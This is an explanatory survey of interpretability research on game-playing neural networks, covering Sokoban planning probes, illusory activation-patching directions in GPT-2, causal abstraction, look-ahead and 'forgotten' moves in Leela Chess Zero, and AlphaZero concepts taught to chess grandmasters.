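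The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, tended to form connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these paths develop during the agent's first moves and rounds of computation. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and often several grew at once. In some puzzles, the arrows first followed an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then switched to a longer one. These examples are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. They are suggestive, but a few puzzles with interesting paths can't show how often it does so.

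Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 puzzles, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The probes' predictions of what the agent would later do improved over those rounds, which the researchers interpret as the plans getting better. But the predictions would also improve if the agent were just settling on a bad plan. The number of puzzles solved is more informative. During training, extra time began to reliably increase the number of puzzles agents solved only once the probes had become fairly accurate. This would be expected if the agents were using the decoded plans to solve the additional puzzles, although, as in the Hex study, many things improve together during training.

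For the interventions, the researchers designed 25 puzzles with a short and a long route to the boxes, and 25 with a short and a long route for pushing the last box to its target. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 puzzles of each type. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the "never" vector to the squares along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the whole puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they used random vectors of similar length.

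| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors worked better in every layer, but the random ones worked surprisingly often. Their success rate with the agent's path had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points across the five sets of vectors. Disturbing the squares on the short path is evidently sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The box's path therefore gives both the most convincing result, in the last layer, and the least convincing, in the first. The 200 puzzles of each type also include only 25 designs, each appearing eight times.

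Part of the effect may have another explanation. The agent never steps onto a wall, so the probes learned "never" partly from wall squares, and adding that vector might make an open square register as a wall. The agent would then be avoiding an apparent obstacle instead of following an altered plan. Direction vectors don't have this problem, because no wall has a direction label, so interventions that used only those vectors would be easier to interpret. Either way, the agent had to work out most of the longer route itself, since the researchers gave it only the first step. There is strong evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them, but weaker evidence that it evaluates them.

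### Effects through an unused pathway

An intervention can produce exactly the predicted action and still give the wrong idea of how a network works. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units, with activations $h=(x,\,0,\,x)$, and its output is

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is *disconnected*. The second would affect the output but is always 0, so it is *dormant*.

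A researcher can give a network the input 5 and swap in activations from a run where the input was 9. If the network uses those activations to represent the input, its output should become 9.

| Swap | Activations after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (9, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Second unit | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Third unit | (5, 0, 9) | 9 |
| Direction halfway between the first and second units | (7, 2, 5) | 9 |

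The last swap works as well as the correct one. The first unit's value differs between the two inputs, and the swap carries part of that difference over to the second unit, which changes the output. A researcher who looked only at outputs would conclude that the network represents its input along this direction, although information about the input doesn't normally reach the output by that route.

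The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Given a sentence such as "When Ann and Ben arrived, Ben gave the key to", the model answers "Ann". To avoid the repeated name, it uses information about whether that name came first or second. An earlier study by Kevin Wang and colleagues found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that supply this information, and heads in layers 9 to 11 that use it. The study found no significant contribution from a block of units in layer 8 that lies between these two groups of heads.

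Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which looks for the direction along which a swap best produces the predicted change in the model's answer. They ran it on the block in layer 8 and on the model's main stream just after that layer. The main stream is a running total to which every component adds its output. The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

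| Swap | Block in layer 8 | Main stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Swapping one direction in the block had a large effect, but swapping the entire block slightly strengthened the right answer, which would be odd if the block supplied the information. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared without the disconnected part, which can't influence anything by itself. In the main stream, all three swaps had similar effects, so the direction found there passes both checks. It also closely matches the direction the later heads are most sensitive to.

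The illusion can easily arise in blocks like this one, which has 3,072 activations but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the possible directions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. Testing on new sentences didn't expose the problem, because the misleading direction also worked for new names, objects and places.

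Similar directions exist for facts. In a larger version of GPT-2, a swap along one such direction could make the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but not once the disconnected part of the direction was removed. This may explain why a popular method for rewriting facts in language models also works in layers that don't seem to store those facts.

Makelov and colleagues accept that the same mathematics could describe a block containing two real representations whose effects cancel out until the swap separates them. They consider this implausible as a general explanation, because nearly every such block between two communicating components would then have to contain a perfectly cancelling pair. They admit that the distinction is artificial in the tiny network, where choosing different axes for the hidden layer would turn the misleading direction into the correct one. In GPT-2, however, the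 new axes would have to mix activations from separate components.

The illusion is less of a threat to the Othello and Sokoban results because their vectors came from probes trained to predict squares, not from a search for vectors that would change the moves. A dormant direction hardly varies between inputs, so giving it weight in a probe would barely improve the probe's predictions. Adding a large vector can still push the activations well outside their usual range, so random vectors of the same length are a useful comparison.

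### What causal abstraction adds

The Othello and Sokoban researchers asked what particular states stand for. Researchers sometimes want to make the larger claim that a network follows a procedure with several steps that depend on one another. *Causal abstraction* is a theory of what would make such a claim true. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares studying a neural network to studying the weather or an economy, where explanations also have to describe huge numbers of interacting quantities in simpler terms. But a simple explanation can sound right and have nothing to do with the network's internal workings.

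Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the theory with a relative of the card test for crows and parrots. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One possible procedure is:

1. Decide whether the first pair matches ($B_1$).
2. Decide whether the second pair matches ($B_2$).
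3. Answer "yes" if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the same.

A network implements this procedure if researchers can translate its activations into these steps so that changes have matching effects on both sides:

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L_i$ is the network after some change $i$, $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the procedure after the corresponding change, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into the procedure's. Changing the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating first and then changing the procedure.

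For example, the network is given two circles followed by a square and a star. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". In another run, the second pair is two triangles. The researcher copies the activations that supposedly represent $B_2$ from that run into the first run. The procedure predicts that the answer will change to "yes", although the second pair in the input is still a square and a star. The score for a proposed translation is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the procedure's.

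In a 2024 study, a network trained on this task failed the test when the researchers matched $B_1$ and $B_2$ to sets of individual units. It passed after they rotated the activations so that each step corresponded to a combination of directions spread over many units.

Unlike testing one state at a time, this method can refute the whole procedure. A state that merely carried information about the second pair could pass a probe, but it would fail here unless it combined with $B_1$ in the right way. The theory also clarifies Harding's requirement that a state could misrepresent something. Suppose a particular pair of different shapes puts the network into the state that stands for a match, and the network then gives the wrong answer. Calling the state mistaken seems natural, but it requires preferring a simpler procedure that fits the network slightly less well. A more complicated procedure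 with this one mistake written into it would fit perfectly, and by that standard nothing went wrong. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler procedures may better predict what a system will do, which is a reasonable ground for the preference but needs checking case by case.

### Translations that fit anything

The theory doesn't specify which translations to allow. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any translation is allowed, some translation will match a network that solves a task to any procedure that solves the same task. Almost any claim about which procedure the network uses would then count as true. The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that each layer can still lead to every possible answer, and that the network has enough units for the steps of the procedure.

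If every input produces a distinct pattern of activations, a flexible enough translation can identify the input from the pattern and look up what $B_1$ and $B_2$ should be. After a swap, it can translate back into whichever activations produce the required answer. The translation can therefore carry out the procedure even if the network doesn't.

Experiments suggest that this problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues used flexible but reversible networks as translations. A network with random weights scored over 80% on the task with two pairs. Language models with random weights scored 100% on the task of choosing between two names, although they couldn't do that task. Small trained models that never learned to choose between the names could also be matched to the procedure, but less accurately. However, one procedure for the two-pair task scored only about 50% even with the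 flexible translation, probably because the translation wasn't powerful enough.

The most common restriction is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. In the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the score for linear translations rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible translation scored almost perfectly from the start. This makes linear translations look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring them. Linear scores were sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear translation may itself learn part of the task. Allowing only linear translations would also miss any concept that a network stores in a non-linear form. Small networks trained to repeat sequences store concepts this way, although Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in a pretrained large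 language model.

Another option is to report how the score changes as the translation becomes more complex, so readers can see how much flexibility a good fit required. This avoids a fixed rule, but nobody has found a principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers had the same argument about probes, and selectivity was one response.

Testing a translation on new cases is more decisive. The flexible translation that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names failed on another, which suggests that it had learned about those names rather than the procedure. But this test wouldn't catch a dormant pathway, since Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction also worked on new names. Repeating the whole search on networks with random weights, as with probes, can catch both problems.

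## A chess network that finds the right move and plays another

When researchers edited the internal states of the Othello and Sokoban networks, the moves usually changed to match. But finding a computation inside a network isn't always enough to predict what the network will do. Three studies have examined a network from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess program, for *look-ahead*, the use of information about future moves in choosing the present one. They found it first in positions where the network plays the right move, and later in thousands of positions where it plays a wrong one.

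The full program chooses its moves by tree search, as AlphaZero does. The studies mainly concern its policy network, which gives a probability to every legal move without search. This network is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and has 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. A bot that used a slightly smaller policy network and no search reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far beyond most amateurs.

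### Puzzles that simple rules don't solve

A good move is weak evidence of look-ahead, because a network could learn that attacking two pieces at once is usually good without considering what happens next. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, therefore looked for positions where such rules of thumb work badly. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of play. They kept a puzzle only if a much smaller Leela network gave each of the player's moves in that line a probability of at most 10%, while the large network gave each at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was easy to predict. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

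In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a separate move, so the rook's move is the third and h4 is its target square.

Because of this selection, the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. The selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones.

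### Squares, links and probes

The network scores a move using the final activations on the square where the piece starts and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it also stores information about future moves on the squares where those moves start and end. To test this, they slightly altered the board in each puzzle, for example by adding a pawn. They chose changes that spoiled the best move for the large network but hardly affected the small network's output. They then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered board into a run on the original, and measured the change in the log odds of the right move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

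Swapping the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Swapping the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

For information about h4 to affect the choice of a knight move to g6, the network has to move it from h4 to g6. Each attention head has 4,096 links, one for every pair of squares, which control how much information passes between them. In head 12 of layer 12, the researchers cut only the link from the third move's target square to the first move's. This lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together.

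Another experiment affected far more puzzles. Some heads mainly link squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from passing on information from that move's target square. They left the link for the move itself intact, so the network could still represent the rook going to h4 but not what it would do there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Doing the same to heads for other types of piece had little effect.

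A probe given the first move's target square identified the third move's target square with 92% accuracy after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15% accuracy on a network with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

The interventions show that the network uses information on these squares, and the probe shows that this information identifies the third move. But all the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, cutting the one link in head 12 mattered less than cutting the other 4,095, so the link's role may be specific to sacrifices.

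### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to longer lines and sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Swapping the fifth move's target square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. Probes for the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, were not very accurate but did better than probes on a random network.

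Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of about one half. When Cruz swapped the activations on the square of the third move in one line, the network often became more likely to begin the other line. Information about both lines therefore seems to affect the network's choice, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

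Cruz acknowledges that these results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Head 12 in layer 12 responds to similar arrangements of target squares whether they occur early or late in a line. A general procedure for looking ahead would do this, but a learned pattern for sacrifices might too. The results support look-ahead in the sense of using information about future moves, but they are weaker evidence that the network compares lines systematically, as a search program does.

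### Reading a move from an intermediate layer

Jenner and colleagues left out puzzles that the network failed, because they saw no reason to expect it to represent the best line in those. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied these failures. They wanted to know which move the network would choose if it stopped after an intermediate layer.

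Each layer has two stages, an attention stage and a feed-forward stage. A stage computes an output from the current activations, adds it to them and rescales the sum:

$$h_i=\text{Norm}\big(\alpha\,h_{i-1}+f_i(h_{i-1})\big)$$

Here $h_{i-1}$ and $h_i$ are the activations before and after stage $i$, $f_i$ is what the stage computes, and $\alpha$ is a constant. To read the move after a given layer, the researchers set $f_i$ to zero in all later stages but keep the rescaling. They then pass the result to the network's usual output stage, which gives a probability for every legal move. This adapts the logit lens, a method for language models.

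Moves read this way from later layers are stronger. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose from 351 before the first layer to 993 after layer 5, 1117 after layer 11, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the whole network.

The whole network solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. For some of the puzzles it failed, an earlier layer had the solution but the final output didn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles", and their results imply there were about 450 among the roughly 1,140 failures.

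For a closer comparison, they applied the earlier study's filters to a larger collection and obtained 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the full network gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier correct moves had been played.

### One puzzle, layer by layer

In one forgotten puzzle, the queen can capture on f1 with check, which forces checkmate on the player's next move. The table shows the probabilities, in percent, of this move and three losing ones.

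| Move | Before layer 0 | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 (wins) | 0.5 | 45.7 | 60.3 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 5.8 |
| Queen takes on h2 | 0.5 | 23.8 | 23.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Queen to c8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 37.0 |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 |

The winning move already leads after layer 0, but that is poor evidence of look-ahead. Four queen captures share 98% of the probability at that point, so the layer may just favour captures. Layer 12 is more interesting because the winning capture rises to 88% while the losing capture on h2 falls from 23% to 3%. It also contains the head that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. The last two layers then reverse the choice, and the network plays the queen to c8.

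Cutting that head's one link lowers the winning move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so even the original 5.8% depends heavily on information from the third move's square.

### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

The same tests gave similar results across the forgotten puzzles. Swapping the third move's square had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, though somewhat smaller than in the solved puzzles. Cutting the single link lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and in 61.6% it had a larger effect than cutting the head's other links together. Probes for the third move reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

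Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether the link helped produce the solutions that later disappeared. They took forgotten puzzles in which swapping had shown look-ahead and the right move still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the link removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, other links or a simpler preference must have been enough to keep it there.

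On the general set, an earlier layer had the solution in about 40% of failures, so failing to play a move is weak evidence that the network never computed it. A network that plays a quiet move and misses a checkmate in two may still have computed the checkmate in an earlier layer. Inferring the move from the network's internals is also unsafe. Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead, but knowing that this mechanism is active in a position isn't enough to predict the move without also knowing what else influences the output and how strongly.

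### A preference for safe play

The forgotten solutions have something in common. In 87.3% of them the player gives up material, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safety. To measure this, they used Stockfish 8's scoring formulas, as McGrath and colleagues had done with AlphaZero. For a formula $c$, they calculated how much layer $\ell$'s preferred moves would change the score on average:

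$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m)-c(s)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, $s$ is the current position and $s_m$ is the position after the move. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent, while late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then used positions from ordinary games to find the direction in the activations that most increased each of these preferences, and pushed the activations the other way. Steering layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats worked best. It raised the solve rate on the general set from 88.6% to 92.4%, and with the best strength the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. It also recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Random directions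 helped much less.

This shows that steering the network towards riskier play often restores the right move. It is weaker evidence about why the network lost the move, because most of these puzzles reward a sacrifice and a bolder player should do better on them anyway. With the same steering, the network solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no lost solution to restore. Sandmann and colleagues say they don't know exactly how the network implements the preference.

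The training objective doesn't seem to cause these mistakes. Leela's policy network learns to match how often a tree search visits each move. On the forgotten puzzles, that search gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the right move. In 77.5% of these puzzles, the probabilities after layer 13 matched the search better than the final output did. Such positions are probably so rare in training that a bias toward cautious moves, which usually helps, carries over to positions where it doesn't. The complete program still finds the forgotten moves with enough search, but it needs more than it would with the probabilities from layer 13.

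### Whether the earlier layers had really found the move

The network never plays the move that researchers read from layer 12. They obtain it by silencing the later layers, so the output stage receives activations it doesn't normally receive. The move could therefore be partly an artefact of the method. Examining every layer also gives many chances to find the right move by luck, especially since 77.9% of the forgotten solutions are captures and some layers are biased towards captures.

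Sandmann and colleagues reply that their method has no trained parts, so unlike a probe it can't learn any chess. Trained versions of the logit lens learn to reproduce the final output, so they would tend to hide disagreements between earlier layers and that output. The moves read from the network also get better with each group of layers, which would be unlikely if the readings were meaningless. The researchers had to choose whether to keep certain constants in the silenced stages, but both options gave nearly the same set of forgotten puzzles, and their solve rates differed by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. Solutions were also forgotten in four other Leela networks.

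In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the solution was still present after the last attention stage, when only one feed-forward stage remained. This is the most convincing check because silencing one stage leaves much less room for distortion than silencing ten layers.

But the top-ranked move just before the last stage may still be only a candidate, because late layers often discard bad moves. In one puzzle that the network solves, layers 9 and 10 favour a queen check that loses the queen, and the final output rejects it. An earlier layer that proposed sacrifices indiscriminately would sometimes be right, especially in puzzles chosen so that the sacrifice works.

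The network's other output, which estimates who will win, gives mixed evidence. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gives the player a better chance after the right move than after the move the network chose. This shows that the network can identify a winning position once the move is on the board, but not that it predicted the win beforehand. In the puzzle with the capture on f1, the estimated chance of winning is 1.4% before the capture and 99.8% after it. Either the last layers suppressed this information too, or the network never worked out that the capture wins.

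The altered boards could help decide between these readings. If an added pawn prevents the checkmate and layer 12 still favors the sacrifice, the layer was probably responding to the look of the position. If it favors the sacrifice only when the checkmate works, the case that it had solved the puzzle is much stronger.

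## Finding and teaching concepts that have no human name

The researchers who probed and edited game-playing networks started with concepts they could name, such as a bridge in Hex or the colour of an Othello disc. A probe needs labels, so it can find only concepts that somebody has already thought of. Researchers found many human concepts in AlphaZero's activations, but AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so it may also sort positions in ways that no player has a word for. The best-known hint of this is move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, in 2016, which surprised both Lee and the commentators. A concept would have to apply to other positions too, so a single surprising move isn't enough to establish one.

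In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new concepts in AlphaZero's chess network and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

### Using preferences instead of labels

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task, and assume that the network stores it as a direction in one layer's activations. A linear probe finds such a direction from labelled positions. Their method uses AlphaZero's own preferences instead:

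1. Collect positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, prefer different moves. The stronger version may know something there that the weaker one hasn't learned.
2. Run AlphaZero's tree search on each position. Record the line of play it prefers and some inferior lines, which the search rated lower or visited less often. Skip pairs of lines that the search rated about equally.
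3. Record the network's activations at every step of each line.
4. Find a vector $v$ that scores the preferred line at least as high as the inferior ones at every step, using as few activations as possible.

The last step is an optimisation problem:

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_{t,j}^{-}\quad\text{for all } t\le T,\ j\le \tilde T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ denotes the layer's activations at step $t$ of the preferred line, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ denotes those at the same step of an inferior line that branches off at step $j$. $T$ is the length of the lines, and $\tilde T$ is the latest branching point. As with the AlphaZero probes, minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$ pushes most weights to zero. A vector of zeros would satisfy these inequalities, so in practice it has to be excluded by an extra constraint, such as requiring the scores to differ by at least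 1.

Suppose a layer has two activations. At the first step, the first activation is higher in the preferred line by 2 and the second by 1. At the second step, the first is again higher by 2, but the second is lower by 1. With a required difference of 1, the solution is $v=(0.5,\,0)$. The second activation has zero weight because it isn't consistently higher in either line.

Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, the researchers reverse the inequality, so the preferred line must have the lower score.

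A real layer has far more activations than one position provides inequalities, so some vector will nearly always satisfy them, even if the differences between the lines of play wouldn't matter in another game. Most of the evidence that a vector represents a concept therefore has to come from the steps after the vector is found.

### Discarding most of the candidates

The researchers first tested whether they could use each vector to teach another network. They searched for *prototypes*, other positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line also scores higher on the vector than an inferior line. The student was the latest saved copy of AlphaZero whose top move matched the finished network's on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the finished network on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

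Students improved much more on the test prototypes after this training than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes achieved what would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors.

However, students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions. The prototypes may be better training material, perhaps because they are harder. Training some students on the prototypes of a different concept would have been a better control. If each group improved most on its own concept, general improvement couldn't be the whole explanation.

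The second filter was for novelty. The researchers calculated the main directions in which the network's activations vary across human games, $u_i^h$, and across AlphaZero's games, $u_i^a$. They then measured how well the first $k$ directions of each kind could reconstruct the vector:

$$\text{novelty}=\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\rVert^2$$

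A positive score means the directions from human games leave a larger error. The researchers kept a vector only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

This is fairly weak evidence that a concept is new to people. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games should be expected to reconstruct them better. The network also trained on games of that kind and may represent them in more detail for that reason alone. Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero's games covered more independent directions than human games in the layers they studied (8,269 against 7,857 in layer 19), although the raw positions were no more varied. But this comparison has the same problem. The failure of strong players to find the moves is better evidence.

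### Four world champions

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, they tried to solve four puzzles per concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles along with AlphaZero's moves and the lines from its search. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random. They never described the concepts or told the players which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

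| Player | First phase | Third phase | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Each player saw between 24 and 31 different positions. Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 after it. The published change for the fourth player is 6 points, which would be correct for a score of 7 out of 16.

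In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, where Black can attack it by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3 anyway, but the pawn's advance has left Black's king more exposed. Four moves after playing the bishop to g5, White gives up the queen, normally valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, normally valued at six together. White comes out better only because the pawn is on h6, and would otherwise be lost.

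In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles in the first phase and two of four in the third.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term aims, often by improving the placement of the pieces. That description would fit many good chess moves, and they acknowledge that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. They also calculated how the concept's vector relates to the vectors for named concepts, and found links to recapturing pieces and to space, the area of the board that a player controls. Both links fit the examples, but a player could not use either to decide when to put the bishop on g5.

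### What the players may have learned

The results suggest that the puzzles for a concept share something an expert can learn from a few examples, but the evidence is thin. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen about 11% of the time. The researchers call the gain statistically significant and report a standard error of 0.12, but an ordinary standard error for changes with this pattern would be at least 0.30.

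There was also no control group, so nobody knows how much the players would have improved without studying these particular solutions. They may have got used to the format, and after seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's answers, they may have started looking for strange quiet moves in every position. Schut and colleagues raise this second possibility and reply that players at this level always look for moves that aren't obvious. That is reasonable, but the first player had missed all 12 puzzles and could have learned a lot just from finding out that the natural move was usually wrong.

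A study could test this by including new positions that resemble the puzzles but in which AlphaZero prefers the natural move. A player who had only learned to distrust natural moves would do badly on them. The study could also teach half the players one concept and the other half a different one, then test everyone on both.

Even a large and specific improvement wouldn't show that the players had learned AlphaZero's concept. Someone who learned to provoke a pawn move before retreating a bishop would solve the g5 puzzle, whatever AlphaZero's network responds to in that position. The improvement also wouldn't show that AlphaZero uses the vector to choose its moves. Showing that would require intervening on the network.

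A failure to teach a concept is also ambiguous, because four examples may be too few or the concept may be useful only to a program that can search thousands of positions. The filters have the same limitation, since they discard any concept that an earlier copy of AlphaZero can't learn quickly or that is stored in more than one direction.

### Breaking a network into parts

Schut and colleagues started from a choice between two lines of play. Other methods first break a layer's activations into parts, then look for what the parts mean. In their study of AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the activations by adding recurring patterns without subtracting any. Several of the patterns made sense to people.

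A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each set of activations from only a few of them. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) combined this with Schut and colleagues' approach by encouraging the dictionary to include features of Leela's activations that differ between better and worse lines of play.

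Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, went further and decomposed both stages of every layer in a Leela policy network. It has 15 layers and 1,024 activations for each square, and it beat a player rated above 2100 in all five games without using search. For each feed-forward stage, they trained a replacement called a transcoder:

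$$z=\text{Top-}K(W_E\,x+b_E),\qquad \hat y=W_D\,z+b_D$$

The replacement takes the same input $x$ as the original stage. Its first step computes 16,384 features for each square and sets all but the 30 largest to zero. The second step adds up the directions that belong to those 30 features, and training brings the result $\hat y$ close to the original stage's output. A similar replacement for the attention stages also shows which squares each feature draws its information from. The replacements account for at least 60% of the variation in each stage's output, but they leave out some of what the network computes.

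### Naming the parts

To name a feature, Lin and colleagues looked at the squares where it was most active and guessed what those squares had in common. For about 20 features, they then wrote a rule that a program could check. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares that fit the rule where the feature is active.

| Proposed meaning | Precision | Recall |
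|---|---|---|
| Square with an opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| Square the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Square where the network's preferred move lands | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Square where the opposing queen threatens checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Square of the same colour as the king's | 100% | 8.6% |

The last feature is inactive on more than 90% of the squares that fit its name, so the name must leave something out. Lin and colleagues suggest that in such cases the network's features are more specific than their rules. As with Malcolm's dog and the oak, several descriptions fit the squares seen so far. With a network, though, researchers can look up as many more squares as they like.

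They also asked three chess players to rate how consistent the active squares looked, from 1 to 5. The transcoder features averaged 4.15 and the attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual units, so breaking the network into features evidently helps. But the strongest player was rated only a little above 2100, so a feature tracking something the players didn't understand could have looked random to them.

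Lin and colleagues chose the 20 or so tested features from nearly half a million because they were interpretable. Others were hard to interpret, and language models can't yet name such features reliably. An unnamed feature might reflect a concept that people lack, or just an error in the replacement layers. Teaching could help distinguish the two. If players studied the squares where a feature was most active and could then predict where it would be active in new positions, they would have learned what activates it, even if they couldn't put it into words.

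Lin and colleagues tested some of the feature names by changing the network's activations. In one position, White's queen can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. One feature supposedly marks the squares that an opposing rook covers along its row. Black has a rook on f7, but a knight on g7 blocks its path, so the feature is active on g7 and not on h7. When the researchers copied the activation to h7, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%. This is the expected result if the name is right, because a rook that defended h7 could capture the queen.

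Another feature marks the player's own pawns. Switching it off for White's pawn on g2 raised the probability of the checkmate to 90.6%, and removing the actual pawn from the board raised it to 91.7%. The close match is good evidence that the feature stands for the pawn.

It is less clear why the pawn matters. Lin and colleagues suggest that it makes the network give too much weight to defence, partly through a feature for exchanging queens. But directly suppressing that feature raised the probability of the checkmate by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with almost 62 for the pawn feature.

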